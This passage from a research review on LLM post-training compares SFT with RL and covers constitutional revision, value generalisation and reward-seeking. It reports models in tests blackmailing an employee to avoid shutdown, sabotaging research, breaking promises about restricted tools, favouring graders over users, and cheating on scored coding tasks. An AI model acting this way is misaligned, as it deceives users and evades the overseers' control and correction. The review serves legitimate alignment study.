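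| SFT on expert answers | 61.8% | 52.0% | 44.8% | 35.3% | 24.3% | 38.9% |
| Self-distillation | 61.8% | 56.8% | 46.6% | 50.1% | 26.7% | 40.4% |
| SFT on resampled answers | 66.0% | 58.6% | 45.8% | 51.6% | 49.5% | 42.0% |
| GRPO | – | – | – | – | 45.7% | 41.4% |

In chemistry and medicine, self-distillation taught the model about as much as SFT and caused less forgetting, but in mathematics it made the model worse. This may be because a small model can't make good use of a solution it reads, or because a teacher that can see the answer skips reasoning the student needs.

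SFT on resampled answers did slightly better than GRPO in mathematics without using a score, although Karan and colleagues tuned the settings for SFT and left GRPO's at their defaults. Answers resampled for one model also worked badly for another, which is strong evidence that closeness to the particular model matters. However, resampling takes a lot of computation. By their formula, an answer of the maximum length, 1,856 tokens, requires generating about 270,000 tokens. In medicine, a single rewrite by the model did almost as well as resampling.

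### When judging is easier than producing

These experiments explain much of RL's advantage without giving scores a special role. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask whether scores add anything when a developer has only a fixed set of human preferences. A developer can fit the policy to those preferences directly, as DPO does, or first train a reward model on them and then use RL. The reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the data does, and sampling from the policy adds none.

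Under ideal conditions, they prove that the two routes lead to the same policy. Any policy defines a reward for an answer *y*, the sum of its log-probabilities:

$$r_\pi(y)=\sum_t \log \pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

If the available reward models are exactly the ones that policies define in this way, fitting a reward model is the same problem as fitting a policy. RL then only recovers the policy that corresponds to the best-fitting reward model.

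The model's own samples don't help without a judgment of their quality, either. A method called SPIN treats expert answers as good and all of the model's samples as bad. Swamy and colleagues prove that one version of SPIN has the same average update as SFT. Penalising every sample equally has no effect on average, because the probabilities must still sum to one.

In practice, though, RL with a reward model usually beats direct training on preferences. To study why, Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise text, using the same optimiser for both methods. They found evidence that the gap does not come only from better control of KL divergence, easier computation or the wider range of data a reward model can use. The best-supported explanation was that judging an output can be simpler than producing one.

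Suppose people prefer medical answers that mention serious risks. A reward model might learn this rule from a modest number of comparisons, while a policy has to learn how to apply it to thousands of drugs. Once the reward model has learned the rule, RL only has to search among policies that score well under it. Direct training on the same comparisons searches a much larger set of policies, including ones that fit the examples through complicated patterns of wording. The reward model therefore makes a simple explanation of the preferences easier to find, even though it adds no information beyond the comparisons.

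This advantage should be largest for tasks like Sudoku, where checking a finished grid is much easier than filling it in. It should be small for questions like who wrote a particular poem, because judging the answer takes about the same knowledge as giving it.

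## Does training on revised answers pass on principles or only wording?

In constitutional revision, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers under written principles, and developers fine-tune on the rewrites. The method relies on the model noticing faults in a finished draft that it couldn't avoid while writing, which it may do if judging an answer is easier than writing one. Developers hope the trained model will follow the principles in situations the rewrites don't cover, but it might only pick up phrases the rewrites share.

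### Draft, critique, rewrite

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, introduced the method at the AI company Anthropic. They started with a model that RL from human feedback had made helpful but not harmless, and with about 183,000 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. For each prompt, the procedure is:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. It criticises the draft under a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, the "constitution".
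3. It rewrites the draft in response to its own criticism.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 on the latest version, with a new random principle each time, until it has written four revisions.

The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on all the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the draft answer recommends an app. The critique is that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. The revised answer advises against it for the same two reasons. Fine-tuning uses only the request and the revised answer, not the principle or the critique, but in this example the revised answer includes the critique's reasons.

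The first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content. Each further revision scored better on a reward model based on people's judgments of harm, but worse on one based on their judgments of helpfulness. Crowdworkers who compared models in conversation found the model fine-tuned on the revisions less harmful than the helpful-only model that had written them, but more harmful than an older model trained by RL on people's judgments of both harm and helpfulness. They also found it less helpful than both.

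A second stage added scores. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and another model picked the less harmful one according to a randomly chosen principle. These choices, together with people's judgments of helpfulness, trained a reward model for RL. The resulting model was significantly less harmful than all the earlier models. It also rarely dodged sensitive questions, which the older RL model often did because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers. Bai and colleagues describe the supervised stage mainly as preparation that makes good answers common enough for RL to find them quickly.

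Small models wrote less harmful revisions if they criticised the draft first, but for large models the difference was barely noticeable. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but its revisions were still generally better than the drafts. Using more principles didn't improve the harmlessness scores either. Large models probably relied more on a general idea of harm they already had than on the particular principle or critique.

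None of this shows whether the trained model learned the principles, because the crowdworkers' conversations resembled the training prompts, and wording copied from the revisions would have been appropriate in many of them. The model could also learn stock wording from RL. When RL training ran too long, the model added reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to hostile prompts.

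### Filtered conduct and rewritten advice

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, come closer to testing for principles, because some of their training data looked quite unlike their tests. They wanted to stop Anthropic's Claude models from doing serious wrong to protect themselves or their goals when acting as agents. In one test, the model reads a company's email and learns that an employee is about to shut it down. It also finds evidence that the employee is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In the other two tests, the model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over the three tests.

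The researchers first tried a single round of expert iteration. They generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas, had the model respond to them, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which a language model judged that it had behaved well. Every target showed the right choice in a situation much like the test, yet fine-tuning lowered the rate of misconduct only to 15%. Selecting transcripts by their scores from the preference model that Anthropic used as a reward model in RL worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues think the preference model was a poor measure of right conduct in such situations.

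They then added an instruction to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and sampled new responses. The most effective version told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. The researchers again kept only the responses that showed good conduct, and they deleted the instruction before training. The new responses were more likely to discuss the model's ethics and values, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3%.

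In the last dataset, the user faces the dilemma instead of the model and asks for advice. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. The model declines to name a threshold. It suggests ways to respond faster within the existing limits and says the decision belongs to the grid's operators and leaders. To produce such answers, the model wrote a response under a temporary instruction to follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should behave. It then rewrote the response with the relevant section of the constitution in view.

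| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Responses to similar dilemmas, filtered for good conduct (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| The same kind of data, written under a temporary instruction about ethics | 3% |
| The same, with 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice, without rewriting the users' requests | 2% |
| Advice, without rewriting the answers | 19% |

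Training on three million tokens of advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas that closely resembled the test, but almost all the benefit depended on rewriting the answers.

### Rewriting, reasons and deleted instructions

According to the longer version of Anthropic's post, the fall from 15% to 3% followed training on new responses that the model wrote under an instruction, not revisions of the old ones. The shorter version, *Teaching Claude why*, attributes the fall to rewriting the responses to include ethical deliberation, so readers could easily mistake it for an effect of revision.

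Both datasets contained only good conduct, and the results were similar when the researchers cut them to 8,000 transcripts each. The difference must therefore come from how the responses were written. Stated reasons are the most likely explanation, but the instruction may also have made the responses longer or more thorough. The uninstructed responses also gave some reasons, so the comparison is between less and more discussion of ethics. In one uninstructed response, for example, an assistant for boat repairs refuses to sabotage a rival system because that would compromise its integrity.

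Deleting the instruction before training, a technique called context distillation, teaches the model to do by default what it previously did only when instructed. Measuring the effect of the deletion would require training on the same responses with the instruction left in. In another variant, the researchers placed good responses after a prompt telling the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals, and misconduct fell further. This suggests that the prompt used in training does matter, perhaps because the model learned to behave well even under pressure to do otherwise.

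The effect of rewriting is clearer for the advice data. The model also had a temporary instruction to follow the constitution when it wrote the original answers, but training on those answers left misconduct at 19%. The instruction alone was enough when the training dilemmas resembled the test, but not when the data consisted of advice. The same model wrote and revised the answers, so the gain didn't come from a stronger teacher.

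Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar view in June 2026 after training Gemini 3 Flash on comparable data. The team recommends saving the most expensive models for critique and rewriting, which seems to be the most important stage to get right. It found that revising even a bad response can work better than a single attempt by the same model, as long as the model is allowed to rewrite everything.

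It is still unclear what the rewriting added. The model was given the constitution and told to bring each answer as close to it as possible, so it could have changed the recommendation, the reasons and the style at once. Having the model rewrite the answers only for clarity would be a useful control.

### Results outside the target test

The advice experiment meets much of the standard for value transfer. The model trains on conversations with a user who has a problem, then is tested in a situation where it reads email, uses tools and faces a threat to itself, so there is little wording it could copy. But the moral content of the situation changed less than its form. The process for generating the training data started from a summary of the worrying behaviour, that a model might take extreme action to advance its interests, and many of the resulting conversations dealt with breaking rules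 or avoiding oversight.

Kutasov and colleagues also used a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour, on which the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Training on dilemmas similar to the target test reduced misconduct on that test but not on the broader assessment.

A released model shows the same pattern. After training on the artificial dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training data it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't trained on those dilemmas. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have thought the problem was solved. This is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments because the two models also differ in other ways.

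None of this shows that corrections pass on principles better than scores do. Kutasov and colleagues mostly used SFT because it made experiments faster. They report similar effects from using the same prompts in RL with suitable rewards, but they give no figures. Such rewards would also have to come from a judge that already recognises good conduct in these situations, and Anthropic's preference model did not. If they are right about the similar effects, the choice of situations and the standard of judgment matter more than whether the critic rewrites or scores.

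Two other results suggest the same conclusion. Google DeepMind's team replaced imitation with a version of DPO, pairing each good response with one the model wrote when its instructions didn't include the desired trait. This sometimes worked slightly better than imitation, but not consistently. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), rewarding beneficial traits in a small set of conversations improved results on 7 of 10 evaluations that differed from the training data, while rewarding general helpfulness in the same conversations produced no significant gain.

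### Several principles can fit the same examples

A set of good examples rarely fits only one principle. For example, in *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on identical conversations in which an assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they like affordable things, because they like American things, or for no further reason.

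Before the fine-tuning, each copy had trained on documents that gave a different explanation for the preferences. The copy whose documents cited affordability later preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The copy whose documents cited American culture took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The fine-tuning conversations were the same, so the explanations must have determined how each copy generalized from them.

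The researchers call this stage model spec midtraining, after the "model spec" in which a developer sets out how a model should behave. The documents supply the principle without correcting or scoring any outputs, and separate examples then teach the model to act on it.

The method also reduced misconduct by agents in tests like those Kutasov and colleagues used. The table gives the average misconduct rate for two 32-billion-parameter models, both fine-tuned on ordinary conversations without tools.

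| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

The documents helped less when there was more data. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on many more conversations with reasoning, its rate of misconduct came close to zero with or without the documents. With enough reasoned examples, a model may therefore learn what it would otherwise learn from the documents.

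Another experiment compared three versions of a model spec with the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third split the rules into more specific ones and was about as long as the second. Both longer versions reduced misconduct. The explanations worked better against one failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful act. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this failure was 20% with only the rules, 12% with the more specific rules and 2% with the explanations.

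Later work is less encouraging. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a 20-billion-parameter model on the same rules with different reasons for following them, or with none, and found little difference in its behaviour. They trained only once on each version, so they could have missed a modest effect, but their result suggests that stating a reason does not always help.

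### Reasons in toy experiments

Anthropic's datasets changed in several ways at once. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested the effect of reasons on much simpler behaviours, where they could change one thing at a time.

In the simplest experiment, a small model learned to put its final answers to mathematics problems in a box. The test was how often it still used a box when asked about other things, such as gifts or technical instructions. Some training sets added a sentence to every example.

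| Training examples | Boxed answers outside mathematics |
|---|---|
| Boxed answers only | 10.3% |
| With "I always put my final answer in" a box | 94.5% |
| The same, but without training on the boxed answer itself | 97.4% |
| With "This is one question from a larger set of problems" | 62.5% |

Stating the policy made the habit of writing the box spread almost everywhere, even when the model wasn't directly trained on it. This fits the claim that reasons help a behaviour generalise. But a sentence unrelated to boxes produced about 60% of that gain. Other irrelevant sentences gave rates from 21.5% to 62.5%.

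De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. One possibility is that the model learns to add the policy sentence to every answer, and the sentence then cues the rest of the pattern. They found that placing the sentence at the start of an answer made a box more likely. But position can't be the whole explanation, because training also worked when the sentence appeared at varying points in the answer.

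Two richer experiments came closer to Kutasov and colleagues' method. In one, a teacher model answered everyday questions about food, pests and pets with animal welfare in mind, then rewrote the answers to make that concern more explicit. A "stripped" version of the answers kept each recommendation but gave practical reasons for it. For example, it might recommend a humane mousetrap because it is easier to clean. Students trained on the original or rewritten answers showed more concern for animals on new questions than students trained on the stripped ones, but didn't bring up animals when asked about programming.

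This is a good way to separate a reason from a recommendation, but the measure makes the result hard to interpret. A judge scored how much concern for animals each answer expressed, so a model that had only learned to write caring sentences would score well whatever it recommended. A better test would have the model choose between two products without explaining its choice.

In the other experiment, the model learned to value its own continued operation. The rewritten answers again had the strongest effect in new scenarios, including one where a help-desk assistant kept recommending that it stay available after the user had asked only for a short note. The stripped answers still argued for keeping the model running, so the experiment compared stronger reasons with weaker ones.

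The researchers also varied which model did the rewriting. Rewrites by a stronger model, GPT-4.1, produced stronger traits, while rewrites by the student itself lowered its score less on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The earlier experiments on forgetting also found less damage when the targets were close to the model's own writing. A critic who rewrites thoroughly may therefore pass on more of a principle but also cause more unrelated damage.

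### The case for surface learning

A sceptic can explain most of these results without assuming that the model learned principles. Fine-tuning on ethical deliberation teaches a model to write ethical deliberation. Once it has written that blackmail is wrong, the most probable continuation is to refuse, just as the most probable continuation of the sentence about boxes is a box. On this account, the model has learned a kind of text that usually comes before good behaviour. If a new situation stops the model from writing that text, or if another habit is stronger, the good behaviour will disappear.

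Models copy the form of their training data. Google DeepMind's team tried to teach Gemini when to ask for clarification. Each training example was reasonable, but the model started asking for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?" The data also contained many answers that opened by validating the user's feelings. When the researchers removed those examples, the share of the model's answers that opened this way fell from 26% to 20%.

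A model can also imitate the wording of careful reasoning without doing the reasoning. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) studies models that have had no post-training. Starting a response with "Okay" led the model to use phrases about checking its work in 97% of responses, compared with 5% when the response began with "To". Yet the model could produce text that resembled reasoning without ever calculating the answer. The cue came from the prompt, not from training on revisions, but a model trained on revised answers could likewise learn to use phrases about checking without doing any checking.

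A model's good conduct may also depend on the name it is given. Before the new training, Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to sabotage research in a test if the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude. Even Claude Opus 4.5, which had the new training, answered differently when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model doesn't fully identify with the character the training describes.

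Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found the most striking gap between words and conduct in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by the rules of an egalitarian charter or by the lowest cost. They trained a 110-billion-parameter model on documents about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which both approaches led to the same choice. When the approaches later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

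Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%. In conversation, the model still recalled the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. In a related RL experiment, a model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning but still chose the cheaper crew.

This result is less damning than it looks, because those 164 examples were the only ones that distinguished the two motives, and all of them favoured profit. A careful human trainee might also conclude from them that the company didn't take its charter seriously. But developers can rarely be sure that a large dataset contains no such examples, and asking the model about its principles wouldn't have revealed the change.

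The same researchers found that principles carried over only partly to rules that the examples left out. They fine-tuned the models on examples covering five of the charter's seven clauses. On the other two, training on the documents raised the large model's compliance from 19% to 53% and a 27-billion-parameter model's from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the documents only described those two clauses, without showing an AI following them.

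Later training can also undo what a model has learned. De la Fuente and Conmy took two models that Li and colleagues had trained to avoid misconduct and continued training them on harmless, unrelated examples. At the worst point, the model trained only on conversations had lost 88% of its improvement, while the one first trained on the documents had lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run. By contrast, Kutasov and colleagues found that better-behaved models kept their lead during later RL, though this RL also rewarded harmless behaviour.

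The carryover from advice to actions is the hardest result to explain if training passes on only wording. A model can use a fixed sentence about boxes in answer to any question, but no fixed sentence resolves the blackmail scenario. After training on advice, Claude Sonnet 4 listed five options specific to that case, including telling the company's leaders about the affair. It rejected this option as a misuse of private information and chose to accept the shutdown. Even if the model made this choice by continuing consistently from text it had written, that text had to apply a general idea to new facts. For predicting its conduct, this is much of what people mean by following a principle.

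Google DeepMind's results also suggest that a model can learn form and substance separately. Models trained with and without the examples that had emotional openings resisted users' delusions about equally well, and all of them did much better than the model without the new data. The team had suspected that these openings, a habit Gemini learned from the training data, made it more likely to confirm delusions.

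Training on examples may teach a model something other than their wording or the principle as people describe it. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four models on one value at a time, by SFT or DPO, and tested them on 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. Training on one value changed how often the models followed others. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted these changes (correlation 0.05), while similarity between the model's internal activity when it applied each value predicted them much better (0.45). A developer who trains a model on revised answers about honesty therefore can't tell from the constitution alone which other values the model will follow more or less often.

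## Do scored samples pass on the scorer's values?

Suppose a critic scores answers about painkillers, giving 1 to those that warn about liver disease and 0 to the rest. A model trained on these scores gets none of the critic's own wording. It could learn to protect the reader, which is what the critic cares about. It could learn features that merely correlate with high scores, such as length, because answers with a warning tend to be longer. Or it could learn to write whatever it predicts the critic will score highly.

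These lessons lead to different behavior if the model comes to believe that a new grader rewards short, cheerful answers. A model that learned to protect the reader keeps the warning, one that learned a habit of writing long answers still does so, and one that learned to please the grader drops the warning.

### Habits that spread alongside good answers

RL can spread a habit that nobody meant to reward. Let *s* be 1 if an answer has some trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let *T* be the share of answers with the trait. If a small update multiplies each answer's probability by 1 + η*A*, where *A* is the answer's advantage and η a small step size, the trait's share changes by

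$$\Delta T=\eta\,\mathbb{E}[sA]=\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(s,A)$$

The two expressions are equal because the advantages average to zero. This is a simple case of the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average of a trait.

Suppose four of eight answers about a painkiller include the warning and score 1, while the other four score 0. The advantage is then +0.5 for each answer with the warning and −0.5 for each answer without it. Three of the answers with the warning happen to end with "I hope this helps", as does one of those without it. The covariance between that phrase and the advantage is 0.125, half the warning's 0.25, so training makes the phrase more common too. Once every answer includes the warning, all the scores are equal, so they do nothing to make the phrase less common again.

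*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on a policy small enough to calculate everything exactly. Each action's reward depended on its hidden quality, and some actions had a trait correlated with that quality. The equation closely matched the trait's rise under GRPO across starting frequencies and correlation strengths. It is only approximate for language models, because training on one answer also changes the probability of others. The long answers that Lambert describes could still have spread through a similar correlation.

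### Opinions before and after preference training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured when a model's opinions change during post-training. They put together 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion, from prompts written by people in 75 countries. At intervals during training, each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o judged whether the answers supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. The researchers checked 100 of these judgments and agreed with 92%.

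SFT changed the models' stances early and by a lot. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with GPT-3.5, became 38 percentage points more neutral on immigration and was close to its peak neutrality after 9% of the training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, became 15 points more supportive. About 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral, and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Nobody collected either dataset to teach opinions, but the models took on the leanings of whatever wrote the examples.

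The researchers then continued training with preference pairs from two widely used datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They compared PPO, which trains a reward model and then uses RL, with DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't use the starting model as a reference. The table shows how many percentage points the supportive share moved with UltraFeedback.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
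| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Climate change | +20 | +1 | +27 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal, which seems fair for the DPO changes but not for a shift of 27 points. Neutral answers became less common in all nine cases. This may partly reflect style, since a model that learns to answer more directly will look less neutral to a judge.

They attribute the mostly small changes to the pairs, which provided little training signal for changing opinions. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers took similar positions and differed in length, tone or style. In terms of the Price equation, the covariance between stance and score was close to zero.

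### Pairs that disagree

To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues made pairs of answers that did disagree. For each of 9,453 prompts, a larger model wrote one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. They labeled every supporting answer as preferred in one version of the dataset and reversed the labels in the other.

DPO raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's share of supportive answers on immigration by 53 points when the pairs favoured support. When they favoured opposition, which the model rarely expressed at the start, it moved only partway, and opposition didn't become its main stance. SimPO raised the supportive share by 15 points. PPO changed it by 0 points when the pairs favoured support and by −2 points when they favoured opposition.

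Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's result to its KL penalty. Chen and colleagues' formula for the target of RL with a penalty of weight β shows how this could happen. If every supportive answer scores Δ more than every opposing one, then

$$\frac{P(\text{support})}{P(\text{oppose})}=\frac{P_0(\text{support})}{P_0(\text{oppose})}\;e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

where *P*₀ is the starting model's probability. Suppose a model that always takes a side supports a policy 20% of the time, and support earns one extra point. With β = 0.5, the target is 65% support. With β = 5, it is only 23%. If both stances score the same, the target stays at 20% however weak the penalty is. A model can therefore keep its old opinions either because the scores don't distinguish between them or because the penalty is too strong for the difference to matter. When Bhatia and colleagues weakened PPO's penalty, stances did move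 further.

The methods also trained on different text. DPO raises the probability of the preferred text, which another model had written, so part of its effect resembles imitation of an opinionated author. PPO can only reinforce stances that appear in the model's own samples. The reward model may also have scored neutral answers unreliably, because its training pairs contained one answer for and one against. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the penalty from these other differences.

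It also measures only opinions, and a model that speaks up for climate action might not weigh emissions when it books someone's travel.

### Gemini without its later training

Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared models' conduct as well as their opinions. The team fine-tuned the pretrained base models of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on the SFT data that Gemini's developers use, then compared them with the production models, which had also been through RL and the other later stages.

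The tests covered several kinds of behaviour:

- choices in ethical dilemmas, and how often the model seemed to realise that it was in a test
- refusals of harmless requests and unsafe answers to harmful ones
- cheating on a programming task, in which the model had to make an algorithm faster and a script that it wasn't allowed to edit measured the time
- a range of behaviours on 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users

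The SFT-only and production models gave very similar results throughout. The team hadn't expected this, and now thinks SFT is an effective stage for influencing Gemini's safety. It warns against extending the claim to other model families and says future versions of Gemini may differ.

Scores might still be able to change such behaviour. If most of Gemini's later rewards were for correct mathematics and working code, they had little to do with how the model handles an ethical dilemma, so the Price equation predicts little change. Scores may also have influenced the model earlier, if models trained by RL wrote some of the SFT data.

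The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) combines the two influences to predict how common a behaviour will be after RL. It uses the behaviour's frequency after SFT and its selective advantage *g*, the number of standard deviations by which its rewards exceed those of the alternatives. In the simplest equation of this kind, each batch adds a constant times *g* to the behaviour's log-odds, the logarithm of *P*/(1 − *P*), where *P* is its frequency. If the constant is 0.02, a behaviour that starts at 1% and has an advantage of 1 reaches 50% in about 230 batches. Over the same number of batches, it stays at 1% with an advantage of 0 and falls to about 0.01% with an advantage of −1.

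The developers set the constant from a single run and used it to predict how much each part of the reward would improve in 318 runs. Predicted and actual gains correlated at 0.79. The same constant, with measurements taken only before RL, also predicted whether a given reward would make a misbehaviour more or less common. On this account, the scores determine the direction in which the model changes from the starting point set by SFT.

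### Rewarding good conduct directly

Scores that reward good conduct can change a model's conduct broadly. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, researchers at OpenAI added a small amount of data that rewarded traits such as honesty, openness to correction and fairness to otherwise ordinary RL. The resulting model did better than one trained without that data, from the same starting point and with the same amount of RL compute, on 44 of 53 evaluations, which covered areas such as deception, cheating and harmful advice.

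The improvements also carried over to other subjects. A model rewarded for good conduct only in conversations about health improved on tests of deception and cheating unrelated to health. When the researchers left out the health and science conversations instead, the model still improved on health. Prompts telling the model to play a harmful character had less effect on it than on the comparison model. It also resisted later training on bad medical advice better than a model without RL, though this difference could come from RL in general.

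Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with public models and their own data. They reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model, with only 100 steps of GRPO. The effect was much weaker on other models. They suspect that their synthetic data wasn't good enough to teach those models much, and that the newer ones had less room to improve.

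A general change in behaviour explains improvement that carries over from health to deception much more easily than copied phrases or length do. But the improvement doesn't show what that change was. Each evaluation has a grader, so a model that had learned to work out what graders reward and produce it might improve on all of them.

### The model's beliefs about its grader

A model that serves its users and one that serves its grader behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what users want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by changing what the model believes about its grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on those beliefs.

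Capable models often recognise a test when the prompt states what the grader wants. In one transcript in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the model concluded that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The researchers therefore fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts, that mentioned the grader's preferences as established fact. The documents never described how an AI behaves, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

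Changing one belief wasn't enough. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents claiming that European law required a certain coding style. It reasoned that the leadership would want to follow the law, and adopted the style. A model that starts writing what the grader likes may likewise assume that users like it too. The researchers therefore put two parties in conflict and trained two copies of each model, reversing the preferences in the second copy. For a coding feature *f*, their measure is

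$$\text{gap}=P(f\mid\text{grader wants }f,\ \text{users don't})-P(f\mid\text{users want }f,\ \text{grader doesn't})$$

If a model uses double quotation marks in 80% of its programs in the first case and 30% in the second, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows its users would have a negative gap, and one that ignores both the grader and its users would have a gap of zero.

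Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused RL run with no safety training. They tested choices with no right answer, such as which quotation marks to use, and averaged the results over 14 coding tests. Later versions sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users or with OpenAI's leadership, though the strength of the trend varied between tests. When the documents instead set users against the leadership, with no grader involved, how much the model favored one over the other changed comparatively little. RL had therefore made the model more sensitive to the grader specifically, rather than to instructions or authority in general.

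The same pattern appeared when more was at stake. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without that tool. One set of documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task while the leadership wants honesty, and the other claimed the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
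|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more than the early version's on which party wanted honesty, although the late version looks more honest in the right-hand column alone. Before reading any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task, so it may already have been acting on that assumption. The early version broke its promise less often after reading either set of documents, probably because both sets drew attention to honesty.

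The researchers checked their measure on models with known aims. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model: one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right party each time. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on its tasks. On one coding feature, the gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for this version and 33 for the original.

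The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and found no such effect. The evidence is modest, since this was one person's project for a training course. But the study tested a public model trained with a finished recipe, whereas the o3 versions came from a run without the safety training that a released model would have. Olmo may also have had too little RL for the tendency to develop.

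### Does varied training favour reward-seeking?

Training a model on many kinds of task should make narrow tricks less effective. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. It predicts that, with the same total compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including seeking reward.

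As a rough calculation, suppose each batch in which a strategy succeeds adds 0.01 to its log-odds. After 1,000 batches in one kind of environment, a trick that works only there and a general habit of working out what the grader rewards have each gained 10. If the same 1,000 batches are spread across 100 kinds of environment, each local trick gains about 0.1, while the general habit still gains 10. Ignoring competition between strategies, a gain of 10 is enough to raise a strategy from one answer in 10,000 to more than two-thirds of all answers.

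*Physics of RL* earlier found a similar result in a toy model. Greater variety can make up for reward-seeking being rarer at the start of training, and the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales.

Trying to do what the user asked also works almost everywhere, and varied training helps it just as much. Reward-seeking has an advantage only where the grader rewards something other than what the user wants and the model can tell what the grader rewards. The prediction therefore gives developers a reason to fix their graders, not to prefer narrow training. Fixing the graders would remove this advantage but not any reward-seeking the model had already learned, because a reward-seeker would then score as well as a model that shared the developer's aims.

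### When the score itself is wrong

Researchers studied the effects of a flawed score well before they measured reward-seeking. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models to predict its scores. They then trained language models on the smaller models' scores. Those scores kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell. For RL, the true score followed the curve

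$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$$

where π₀ is the starting model and *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the true score is highest at a KL divergence of about 7 and is back at its starting level by about 55. Larger reward models delayed the decline. Adding a KL penalty worked much like stopping early, so it limited the damage without making the reward model any more accurate.

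This law describes a gradual loss of quality on the model's training task. A model that learns to cheat may also change in other ways. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which models learned to exploit flaws in the scoring of coding tasks similar to those used for real products. In some evaluations unrelated to cheating, the models behaved deceptively or tried to sabotage work.

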